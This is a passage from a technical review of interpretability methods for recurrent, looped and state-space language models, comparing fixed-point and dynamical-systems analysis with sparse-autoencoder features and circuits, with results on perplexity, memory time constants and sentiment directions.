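where the last factor also includes the effect of the weights on $y_0$. In the example above, $J$ is 0.5, so the inverse is 2, which is indeed the derivative of $2e$. The formula needs only the final state, so memory use doesn't grow with the number of steps. On a line attractor, $J$ has an eigenvalue of 1 and the inverse doesn't exist.

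Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad suggest that this inverse steers training away from unstable fixed points. But they replace it with the identity in their language models to save time, so the argument doesn't apply to those models as trained. In a small test, the full inverse lowered perplexity only from 34.05 to 33.91 and made each training step take 2.7 times as long.

They compared models of the same size trained on the same data. Lower perplexity is better, and CORE is a collection of language benchmarks.

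| Model | Size | Perplexity, web text | Perplexity, Lambada | CORE score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 770M | 13.08 | 22.37 | 22.42 |
| Parcae | 770M | 12.49 | 19.71 | 25.07 |
| Attractor Model | 770M | 12.09 | 15.21 | 26.83 |
| Transformer, twice the data | 1.3B | 11.95 | 17.26 | 25.45 |

The gains are largest on Lambada, which tests whether a model can use a long passage to predict its last word. Attractor Models also needed 25–31% less computation to train than Parcae. They beat the larger transformer on two of these three measures.

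A version with 27 million parameters, trained on about 1,000 examples per benchmark, solved 91.4% of hard Sudokus and 93.1% of hard mazes. TRM, a rival design, scored 0% on both at that size. At 7 million parameters, TRM did better than the first design, solving 74.7% of the Sudokus and 85.3% of the mazes, against 54.3% and 46.7%. The general-purpose language models tested all scored 0%, but they date from early 2025, so their results are weak evidence about current models.

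After training, the language models performed best with one solver step and almost as well with none, because training had moved the proposal $y_0$ close to the fixed point. The fixed point therefore matters mainly as a training target, and a researcher who studied only the trained model's solver steps would miss most of the computation.

### A fixed point that moves

The Continuous Thought Machine, the image classifier with strongly non-normal Jacobians, combines recurrence over depth with a memory that changes as it runs. At each of its 50 steps, or ticks, it updates its state and a running average of how pairs of units have been active together. That average determines which part of the image it attends to next.

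Hannagan froze the memory at a given tick, which turns the update into an ordinary map, and iterated that map. The iteration converged for 3,055 of 3,072 combinations of image and tick. The spectral radius was below 1 at every fixed point, with a median of 0.15 and a maximum of 0.95. Another 3,456 runs, started from random states or from other images' states, all reached the same fixed points as before.

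With an eigenvalue of 0.15, a perturbation decays with a time constant of about half a tick. The state can't store much for longer than that, so long-term information has to be in the running average. The average's learned decay is negligible over 50 ticks, so it is an integrator built into the architecture.

The fixed point changes at every tick because the memory does, and the state follows one tick behind. The state's mean distance was 5.9 from the previous tick's fixed point and 41.4 from the current one. This lag is largely due to the strong contraction, since each update moves the state most of the way to a fixed point that then shifts. Based on the eigenvalues of the linear approximation, one update should shrink the state's distance from that update's fixed point to 0.14 of its size, close to the measured 0.11 (both medians).

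An untrained machine also contracts, with a median spectral radius of 0.05. Keeping the trained image-processing layers and randomising only the recurrent part gave 0.24. An attractor in this architecture is therefore no evidence that training put it there. The same is true of looped language models that re-read their input, since Blayney and colleagues found fixed points in ones with random weights. The information in a fixed point is better evidence of learning. Hannagan trained a linear classifier to distinguish 50 image classes, and it reached 82% accuracy using the fixed point at the first tick, compared with 75% using the average of the image features.

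### Memory times in state-space models

*State-space models* such as Mamba are recurrent over time, and each of their layers updates its state linearly:

$$h_t = \bar{A}_t h_{t-1} + \bar{B}_t x_t, \qquad \bar{A}_t = \exp(\Delta_t A).$$

In Mamba, $A$ is diagonal, so the eigenvalues of $\bar{A}_t$ are its diagonal entries and no search or linearisation is needed. Each entry of the state is a one-number integrator like the one in the first section, with a multiplier between 0 and 1. The step size $\Delta_t$, which the layer computes from the current input, acts as a gate.

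If an entry of $\exp(A)$ is 0.5, its multiplier is $0.5^{\Delta_t}$. With $\Delta_t = 0.01$ the time constant is 144 tokens, and with $\Delta_t = 1$ it is 1.4. Because the step size changes from token to token, no single eigenvalue sets the memory time. Rickenbach, Trisovic and colleagues (2025), in *Eigenvalues as a Metric for Memory Dynamics in Sequence Models*, show that how much of an input remains depends on the product of the multipliers at all the steps since it arrived. They also rewrite attention as a linear recurrence whose multiplier can exceed 1, which restores the weight of earlier inputs.

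Some layers of Mamba seem to specialise in long memory. In *Timesteps of Mamba Align with Human Reading Times*, Yamamoto, Isono and colleagues (2026) found that the step size in many layers of a 24-layer model rises at the start of a sentence, clearing old information. Layers 16 and 17 don't follow this pattern. Disabling either layer sharply reduced the model's ability to repeat a six-digit number from the start of a text of several hundred tokens, and without layer 17 it failed completely even at 600 tokens. Disabling layer 0 had the same effect, though, so a layer may be necessary for this test without serving as a memory.

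Linear attention models are also linear in their state. One such model, DeltaNet, uses the transition matrix $I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top$, where the vector $k_t$ depends on the input. Its eigenvalue is $1 - \beta_t \lVert k_t \rVert^2$ along $k_t$ and 1 in every other direction, so each token overwrites one direction and leaves the rest unchanged. *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (2024) extends the eigenvalue range from the usual [0, 1] to [−1, 1]. With an eigenvalue of −1, each 1 in a sequence can flip the sign of a single number, which then records whether the count of ones is odd or even. According to *DeltaProduct* (2025), a single DeltaNet layer can then solve this task.

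### Ordinary language models as dynamical systems

An ordinary transformer isn't an obvious candidate for fixed-point analysis. *Chaos in reason* (2026) distinguishes two paths one could study: one token's state as it passes through the layers, and the newest token's state as the model generates text. The layers have different weights, so the first path has no single update whose fixed points one could find. Along the second path, the context grows with every token. Farid (2026) points out in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* that the full state therefore never repeats, and that an "attractor" in generated text can concern only the most recent tokens.

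Repetition loops, in which a model writes the same phrase over and over, are attractors in that weaker sense. Farid found that the chance of leaving a loop in the GPT-2 and Pythia models is roughly $e^{-g/T}$ per token, where $g$ is the gap between the scores of the repeated token and its best competitor, and $T$ is the temperature, which controls how random the choice of token is. Escaping within $N$ tokens therefore needs a temperature of about $g/\ln N$. Farid used this account to design three methods that removed the loops, but none produced more coherent text than the best fixed temperature.

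Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, changed the feedback to obtain a system with a fixed update rule. The model reads a fixed prompt followed by one vector $x$. Instead of choosing a next token, it averages the vectors of all tokens, weighted by their predicted probabilities, and this average becomes the next $x$. For models that use the same token vectors for input and output, the Jacobian of this map is

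$$\frac{1}{T}\,\Sigma_p\,J_h,$$

where $\Sigma_p$ is the covariance of the token vectors under the predicted probabilities and $J_h$ is the Jacobian of the transformer itself. At very high temperatures the factor $1/T$ makes the map contract to a single fixed point. At very low temperatures one token usually takes nearly all the probability, which makes $\Sigma_p$ vanish. In between, the map can expand small differences.

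Jones tested fifteen models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Changing the temperature, or adding a steering vector to a middle layer, moved the loop between repeating text and chaos. In the region Jones mapped most closely in the smallest model, a test over a few hundred steps classed 30% of the settings as chaotic. Some of these were only long transients, but 74% of a random sample of them were still chaotic after 100,000 steps.

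The loop also has ghosts like those Sussillo and Barak described, left by repeating orbits that have disappeared. Jones used the model's derivatives to predict in advance how long the state would stay near them, and 42 of 48 predictions were correct to within one cycle of the orbit. This is some of the best evidence that derivative-based analysis can be accurate for a full-sized transformer's update. The result applies only to the modified feedback, and Jones notes that ordinary sampling with a growing context is a different system.

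### What carries over from the older method

The basic steps carry over well to looped language models, but most studies find fixed points by running the loop, so they miss saddles. Minimising the speed $q$ or using Newton's method, as Jones did for repeating orbits, would find these too. *Fractal basins trap latent reasoning* (2026) shows why saddles matter by following a small looped transformer as it learns to solve systems of linear equations in integers. Wrong solutions are attractors early in training but later become saddles, and the states go on to the fixed point of the correct solution.

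Whether different networks learn the same dynamics is also a question for looped models. *Dynamical phase selection controls compute scaling in looped transformers* (2026) reports that networks with the same architecture, training objective and performance can settle in qualitatively different ways, depending strongly on their initial weights.

No study published by November 2026 appears to have shown a line attractor that explains a language model's behaviour on a task. The closest results concern separate regions of state space. *Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications* (2026) identifies states that stand for a concept, such as "subtract 2", and adds them to a middle layer to make a model perform the operation. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) describes a basin for refusing requests. Moving the activations at one token into this basin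 is enough to make a model refuse a harmless request. These results resemble the discrete memories of the three-bit network more than the running tally held by a line attractor.

Carry loops and state-space models are the most promising places to look for a line attractor. A carry loop that settles has to keep the prompt in its state, and a continuum of fixed points is one way to do that. State-space models already provide partial evidence. Rickenbach and colleagues trained several on IMDb film reviews, and the accurate ones had many eigenvalues near 1, at least in the first layer. Nobody seems to have tested whether positive and negative words push the state in opposite ways along those slow directions, or whether the models' classifications depend on them.

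## Comparison with features and circuits

Researchers who study language models and image classifiers mostly explain them in terms of features and circuits. A feature is a direction in a network's activations that represents a recognisable property, such as text being in French. A circuit is a set of features or units, with the weights between them, that together carry out a computation. This approach dates from *Zoom In* (Olah, Goh and colleagues, 2020) and rests on the claims that networks contain meaningful features, that weights connect these features into interpretable circuits, and that similar features and circuits appear in different models.

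Individual units often respond to several unrelated properties, probably because networks represent more properties than they have units. Since about 2023, the main tool for separating these properties has been the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small network trained to rebuild another network's activations $h$ from a few entries in a large dictionary:

$$a = \max(0,\; E(h - b)), \qquad \hat h = b + \sum_i a_i d_i.$$

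Row $i$ of the matrix $E$ detects feature $i$, the number $a_i$ is how active the feature is, and the vector $d_i$ is its direction. Training minimises $\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2$ plus a penalty on the activities $a_i$, so that only a few features are active at once.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, reports that researchers were extracting features from models with billions of parameters by mid-2024. Among the problems it lists with sparse autoencoders are features that never activate, duplicate features, and dictionaries that differ between random starts. It also lists transfer to architectures other than transformers as an open problem. Both approaches have roots in work on recurrent networks. In 1991 Jeffrey Elman applied principal components analysis to the hidden states of a small recurrent network and followed their paths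 as it read sentences.

### Two kinds of explanation

| | Fixed points and dynamics | Features and circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of explanation | States where the network comes to rest, and the flow around them | Directions in the activations, and the weights between them |
| Role of the input | Constant during the search, then a push on the state | Varied across many texts to see what activates each feature |
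| Complete account | Predicts where the state goes from any point the network visits | Reproduces the output from named parts and their connections |
| Test of causes | Move the state or remove a subspace, then let the network run | Remove, replace or amplify a feature or component |
| Largest systems | Usually up to about a thousand units, on one task | Billions of parameters, though circuits usually cover one behaviour |

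The most important difference is how the two methods treat their input. A standard SAE treats the activations at each token as a separate sample, so it can't learn anything from their order. If a feature stays active for 50 tokens, the SAE can't show whether the network stored the property or recomputed it at every token. Fixed-point analysis addresses this question, but it needs a sensible constant input and a state that settles.

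The causal tests are more alike. Removing the modifier subspace from the sentiment GRU is the same operation as ablating a set of feature directions in a transformer. The timing of the intervention matters more in a recurrent network, though, because the same weights keep processing the altered state.

SAEs are also easier to apply to large models than fixed-point analysis. The same SAE method works on almost any layer of a large model, and other models can help label the features. A fixed-point analysis usually starts from a task whose relevant states a researcher can plot and recognise, but a general-purpose language model performs thousands of tasks and has no obvious single set of slow points to look for.

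### One classifier in both vocabularies

The Yelp sentiment classifier is a good test of how far the two descriptions agree. Near a fixed point, a word $x$ changes the stored tally by $\ell_1 \cdot J_{\text{inp}}\,x = (J_{\text{inp}}^\top \ell_1) \cdot x$, so the vector $J_{\text{inp}}^\top \ell_1$ acts as a detector of valence. The network writes the result along the right eigenvector $r_1$. Similarly, an SAE detects a feature with a row of $E$ and writes it with a vector $d_i$.

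In the GRU trained on the same reviews, the modifier subspace acts as a context feature that changes what the valence detector does after words such as "not". If we keep one term of the bilinear rule and call the position along the line $p$, the mechanism is

$$p_t = \lambda_1 p_{t-1} + \ell_1 \cdot J_{\text{inp}}\,x_t + \bigl[(h_{t-1} - h^*) \cdot m\bigr]\,(\ell_1 \cdot A\,x_t).$$

As a circuit, this consists of a valence detector that feeds a tally, a connection of strength $\lambda_1$ from the tally to itself, and a negation feature that multiplies the detector's output.

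A common way to find a feature is to subtract the average activation on negative examples from the average on positive ones. In a classifier with a line attractor, the states at the ends of reviews differ mainly along the line, so this method would find something close to the writing direction $r_1$, not the detecting direction $\ell_1$.

In the two-unit example from the section on linearisation, $r_1 = (1, 0)$ and $\ell_1 = (1, 1)$. Suppose an input pushes the state by $(0, 1)$ and a researcher immediately deletes the state's component along $r_1$. That component is zero, so the deletion does nothing, and the network still stores the whole input. Erasing the memory in one step requires subtracting $(\ell_1 \cdot \delta)\,r_1$ from the displacement $\delta$. This leaves $(-1, 1)$, which decays to zero. (Deleting the component along $r_1$ after every step also works.)

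The translation fails in two ways. First, the eigenvectors depend on the state. Maheswaranathan and colleagues point out that both Jacobians change with the fixed point, so the classifier has a different valence detector at each position on the line. In the Yelp LSTM, words push the state by similar amounts all along the line, so a single feature is a reasonable summary. A single feature would be a bad summary of the 2013 decision network, where the selection vector changes direction between contexts. A list of that network's detectors is useful only if it also gives the region of state space where each one applies.

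The eigenvector analysis also doesn't identify the units or weights that compute the valence it gives each word, so someone looking for a circuit would still consider it incomplete. The vector $\ell_1$ is a row of the inverse of the full eigenvector matrix, so it depends on all the modes at once, and in an LSTM each entry of the Jacobian combines the effects of several gates. Maheswaranathan and colleagues chose to study the whole state partly because earlier work suggested that interpretable units are no more important than others.

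### A sentiment unit and a sentiment direction

Sometimes a single unit is very informative. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained an LSTM variant with 4,096 units to predict the next byte in 82 million Amazon product reviews, without sentiment labels. They fitted a linear classifier to the final cell states, with a penalty that favours few units, and noticed that one unit tracked sentiment. A threshold on this unit alone classified 92.30% of IMDB test reviews correctly, and a classifier using all 4,096 units reached 92.88%. When they held the unit at +1 or −1 during text generation, the network wrote mostly positive or mostly negative reviews.

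A line attractor could run along the axis of a single LSTM unit if that unit's forget gate stays near 1 and its value hardly affects the gates. The unit would then integrate its input on its own, storing the result as one number. This alignment seems more likely in an LSTM than in a vanilla RNN because LSTM gates act on each unit separately.

Radford and colleagues did not look for fixed points, but some of what they report suggests that the sentiment unit is a leaky integrator. They describe it as an estimate of *local* sentiment, and they suspect that the model gives too much weight to the last few sentences of long documents because it reads bytes. To retain 84% of the first word's effect over a 175-word review (roughly 1,000 bytes), as the Yelp LSTM does, the unit would need a time constant of about 5,700 bytes. Measuring its actual time constant would be an easy check.

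Transformers also represent sentiment along a direction. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023), Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues looked for this direction in GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of small language models, using template sentences such as "I thought this movie was incredible". Five methods gave similar directions in GPT-2, with cosine similarities between 0.73 and 0.99, compared with at most 0.02 for a random direction.

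To test whether the models use the direction, they replaced the activation's component along it with the value from a text of opposite sentiment. In a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters, the best direction, which they had trained specifically to change the output, reversed every prediction on the template sentences and 53.5% of predictions on phrases from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. Directions from the four simpler methods reversed only 12–17% of the Treebank predictions. The direction clearly affects predictions on real text, but most of that effect depends on training it to change the output.

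Tigges and colleagues also found that the models partly stored sentiment at punctuation marks and names, instead of keeping a running total in one place. They took Treebank reviews that contained a comma and that a larger Pythia model classified correctly, then removed the sentiment direction. Accuracy fell from 100% to 62% when they removed it at every token, and to 82% when they removed it only at commas. Removing random directions changed accuracy by less than one point.

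The model relied more on punctuation when the relevant phrase was further back. In short stories about two people who like or hate parties, changing the values stored at the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of changing the phrases before them. With 22 irrelevant tokens added after each phrase, the ratio rose to 1.15.

These stored summaries don't need a slow mode. Attention at the end of the text can read the activation at an early comma directly, so the value doesn't decay in between. This avoids the fine-tuning problem, although the transformer has to keep the activations of every earlier token.

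GPT-2 and a GRU also handle negation in different orders. In GPT-2, the sentiment activation for words such as "fail" in "You never fail" was negative in the early layers and usually changed sign in later layers. A GRU changes its response to "bad" before it reads the word.

Tigges and colleagues suspect that the sentiment direction could split into more specific features. They also point out that the question of whether a model has one two-sided direction or separate positive and negative ones is not well defined, because if one direction measures how emotional a word is and another measures its sentiment, their sum and difference give a positive and a negative direction. The same ambiguity affects Naiman and Azencot's claim that a GRU keeps separate tallies of positive and negative words, since two tallies hold the same information as their sum and difference.

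### From dynamics down to weights

Some researchers start from the dynamics and work down to the weights. In *Operative dimensions in unconstrained connectivity of recurrent neural networks* (2022), Krause, Cook and colleagues asked which parts of a trained weight matrix a network needs. They trained vanilla RNNs with 100 units on the context-dependent decision task and the sine-wave task. The activity had fewer than ten important dimensions, but the weight matrices had many more. One decision network needed the top 88 principal components of its weights to recover its performance.

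Their alternative is to rank the directions in the weight matrix $W$ by how much the dynamics change without them. Removing a unit-length direction $a$ gives $\hat W = W - a\,a^\top W$. If $r$ is the vector of unit outputs, the network's next state changes by an amount proportional to

$$\lvert a \cdot W r \rvert.$$

This is largest when $a$ points along $Wr$, the total recurrent input at that state. The *operative dimensions* for the outputs of the weight matrix are therefore the main directions in which the recurrent weights push the state along the paths the network follows.

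Fifteen of these dimensions kept the error to at most four times the original on the decision task, and 29 did so for the sine waves. Dimensions computed from one context worked poorly in the other, but dimensions computed from trials with one answer worked fairly well for the other answer. This fits a separate line attractor for each context, with the two answers at opposite ends of the line. The pattern wasn't visible in the raw weights or in individual units.

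The ranking depends on which states the researcher samples, and random states gave much worse results. It also identifies which weights matter but doesn't explain what they do.

Valente, Pillow and Ostojic, in *Extracting computational mechanisms from neural data using low-rank RNNs* (2022), recorded the activity of a trained network and fitted a simpler network to it, unit by unit, with a recurrent weight matrix of very low rank. A rank-1 network reproduced the activity on the decision task. When they instead kept only the top components of the original matrix, they needed a rank of 4 or 5 to do as well, and a much higher rank under some training settings.

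In the copy, units fell into groups according to their weights, and two groups responded strongly to the context inputs. Silencing either group impaired performance in only one context. When Valente and colleagues silenced the same units in the original network, the impairment was the same, although these groups had not been apparent in the original's weights. The copy therefore predicted the effect of silencing units in the original, which is good evidence that it captures something real.

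A rank-1 copy of a trained network may match its activity and the effects of lesions but use a different mixture of mechanisms, so the match doesn't settle how the original selects its input. Pagan and colleagues argue that a rank-1 network can only change its inputs, whereas ordinary training mostly produces networks that change the selection vector.

Networks that perform many tasks can reuse parts of their dynamics. *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* (Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo, 2024) describes networks trained on a collection of short laboratory tasks. These networks had recurring pieces, such as attractors, decision boundaries and rotations, which the paper calls *dynamical motifs*. For example, tasks that required remembering an angle used the same ring attractor.

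In networks whose units could only have positive activity, clusters of units implemented the motifs, and lesioning a cluster impaired particular parts of what the network could do. A motif therefore describes the network at a level between single units and the whole, and it resembles a circuit that several behaviours share. The clusters depended on the restriction to positive activity, so motifs don't always correspond to groups of units.

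Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, traced one mechanism from the flow down to the weights. They trained vanilla RNNs, with random noise as the only input, to imitate hidden Markov models, which switch at random between a few hidden states, each with its own output probabilities. Without noise, the trained networks had just one fixed point, rather than the obvious solution of one attractor per hidden state. With noise, the state moved around a closed orbit, lingering in slow regions that corresponded to different outputs.

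Linearising around the fixed point explained little because the network never runs without noise. Torre and colleagues instead ran many short simulations from different states and measured how long the most likely output took to change. This divided the orbit into slow regions, fast transitions between them, and *kick zones* where the transitions start.

In a network imitating a two-state model, two groups of three units controlled the transitions. These "kick neurons" are silent in the slow regions and close to their activation threshold in the kick zones, where a little more noise can switch them on. Larger groups of units accumulate the noise, excite one set of kick neurons and inhibit the other. Silencing the kick neurons, or removing the noise that reaches them through these larger groups, trapped the state in a slow region. Doubling the kick neurons' activity made the state overshoot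 the next region. The same changes to other units did not have these effects. This is the most complete chain of evidence in any of these studies, but the network has only 150 units and imitates a very simple process.

Researchers have also started to apply feature methods to recurrent states. In *WriteSAE*, Young (2026) studied language models whose state is a matrix. Each token updates this state by adding the outer product of two vectors. An ordinary SAE learns vectors, which can't replace such an update. WriteSAE learns matrices of the same form, $v_i w_i^\top$, so a researcher can replace the model's update at one token with a learned one.

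In a version of Qwen3.5 with 0.8 billion parameters, the learned update kept the model's predictions closer to the original than deletion did at 92.4% of 4,851 positions. Young also derived a formula for the effect of a small added update on the score of a later token:

$$\Delta\text{score} \approx G\,(w_i \cdot q)\,(v_i \cdot u).$$

Here $G$ is the product of the forget gates since the update, $q$ is the vector with which the model reads its state at the later token, and $u$ is the output vector of the scored token. The matching expression for a mode of a linearised network is $\lambda^k\,(\ell \cdot J_{\text{inp}}\,x)\,(w \cdot r)$, where $w$ is the readout. In both expressions, one factor gives the share of the update that survives and another gives its effect on the output. The formula containing $G$ predicted the measured changes for eight features in one part of the model with a median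 $R^2$ of 0.98.

The same recipe did no better than chance (48%) in a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, and the formula failed both there and in Mamba-2. Deletion is also a lenient comparison, because removing every update that matched one class of learned features increased the model's loss by only 0.005 bits per token. Those updates therefore contribute little for a replacement to reproduce.

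### Objections and replies

Dynamical accounts have mostly covered low-dimensional tasks. Valente and colleagues acknowledge that their decision and matching tasks are especially prone to low-dimensional solutions, and Krause and colleagues leave open whether their method extends to harder problems. The method of Valente and colleagues can handle some increase in difficulty, however. When they trained networks to recall the $K$th most recent of a series of positive and negative pulses, the required rank grew only linearly with $K$, although the number of possible memories doubles with each extra pulse. This is encouraging for memory tasks, but a language model has to track many different kinds of information at once, and nobody has shown that its dynamics break down into a manageable number of motifs.

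Another objection is that dynamical analysis can miss computations that cause little variance, as the 2019 study missed the modifier subspace that its follow-up found. SAEs have a similar weakness because they are trained to minimise squared reconstruction error, and low-variance directions contribute little to that error. For example, in Young's results, the SAE for the larger Qwen model had about a quarter of the reconstruction error of the SAE for the smaller model, yet its updates failed the replacement test. With either method, intervening is a better way to judge importance than measuring variance or reconstruction error.

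Feature dictionaries also aren't unique. In WriteSAE, fewer than 1% of the learned updates matched closely between two training runs on the same model, so a claim about one feature may not hold for a retrained dictionary. Broader descriptions are more consistent between runs. The proportions of different kinds of update were stable in Young's runs, and Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) cite evidence in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that the subspaces occupied by SAE features are reproducible even when individual features are not.

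A matrix determines its eigenvectors up to scale when its eigenvalues differ. But when several eigenvalues are nearly equal, a tiny change to the weights can mix their eigenvectors thoroughly, and only the subspace they span is stable. For gated networks with many eigenvalues near 1, it is therefore safer to describe the slow subspace than to interpret each slow mode.

The remaining objection is that SAEs treat each moment separately. This is a more serious problem for recurrent models than for transformers, because a recurrent model's state mixes all the earlier inputs, and a list of active features doesn't show which will persist. In transformers, circuits can include connections between positions. Tigges and colleagues, for instance, followed sentiment from an adjective to a later word and from there to the prediction.

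Hu and colleagues argue that neurons, features, circuits, population geometry and dynamics are compatible descriptions of computation at different scales. They recommend treating the choice of level as a hypothesis and testing it against neighboring levels. This seems right for the sentiment classifier. An SAE's activations can't be negative, so it would need at least two features, one for positive and one for negative reviews, to represent what a fixed-point analysis describes as a single coordinate along a line. Both descriptions could be accurate, and the line would add that the stored value persists between words.

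Accounts at different scales can still conflict. They are compatible if one correctly predicts the result of an intervention described in terms of the other, as happened when Valente and colleagues silenced units in the original network. An equivalent test for the Yelp LSTM would find the units that contribute most to $\ell_1 \cdot J_{\text{inp}}\,x$, silence them, and check whether the LSTM stops adding new sentiment but keeps the total it has already stored. None of the sentiment studies described here includes that experiment.
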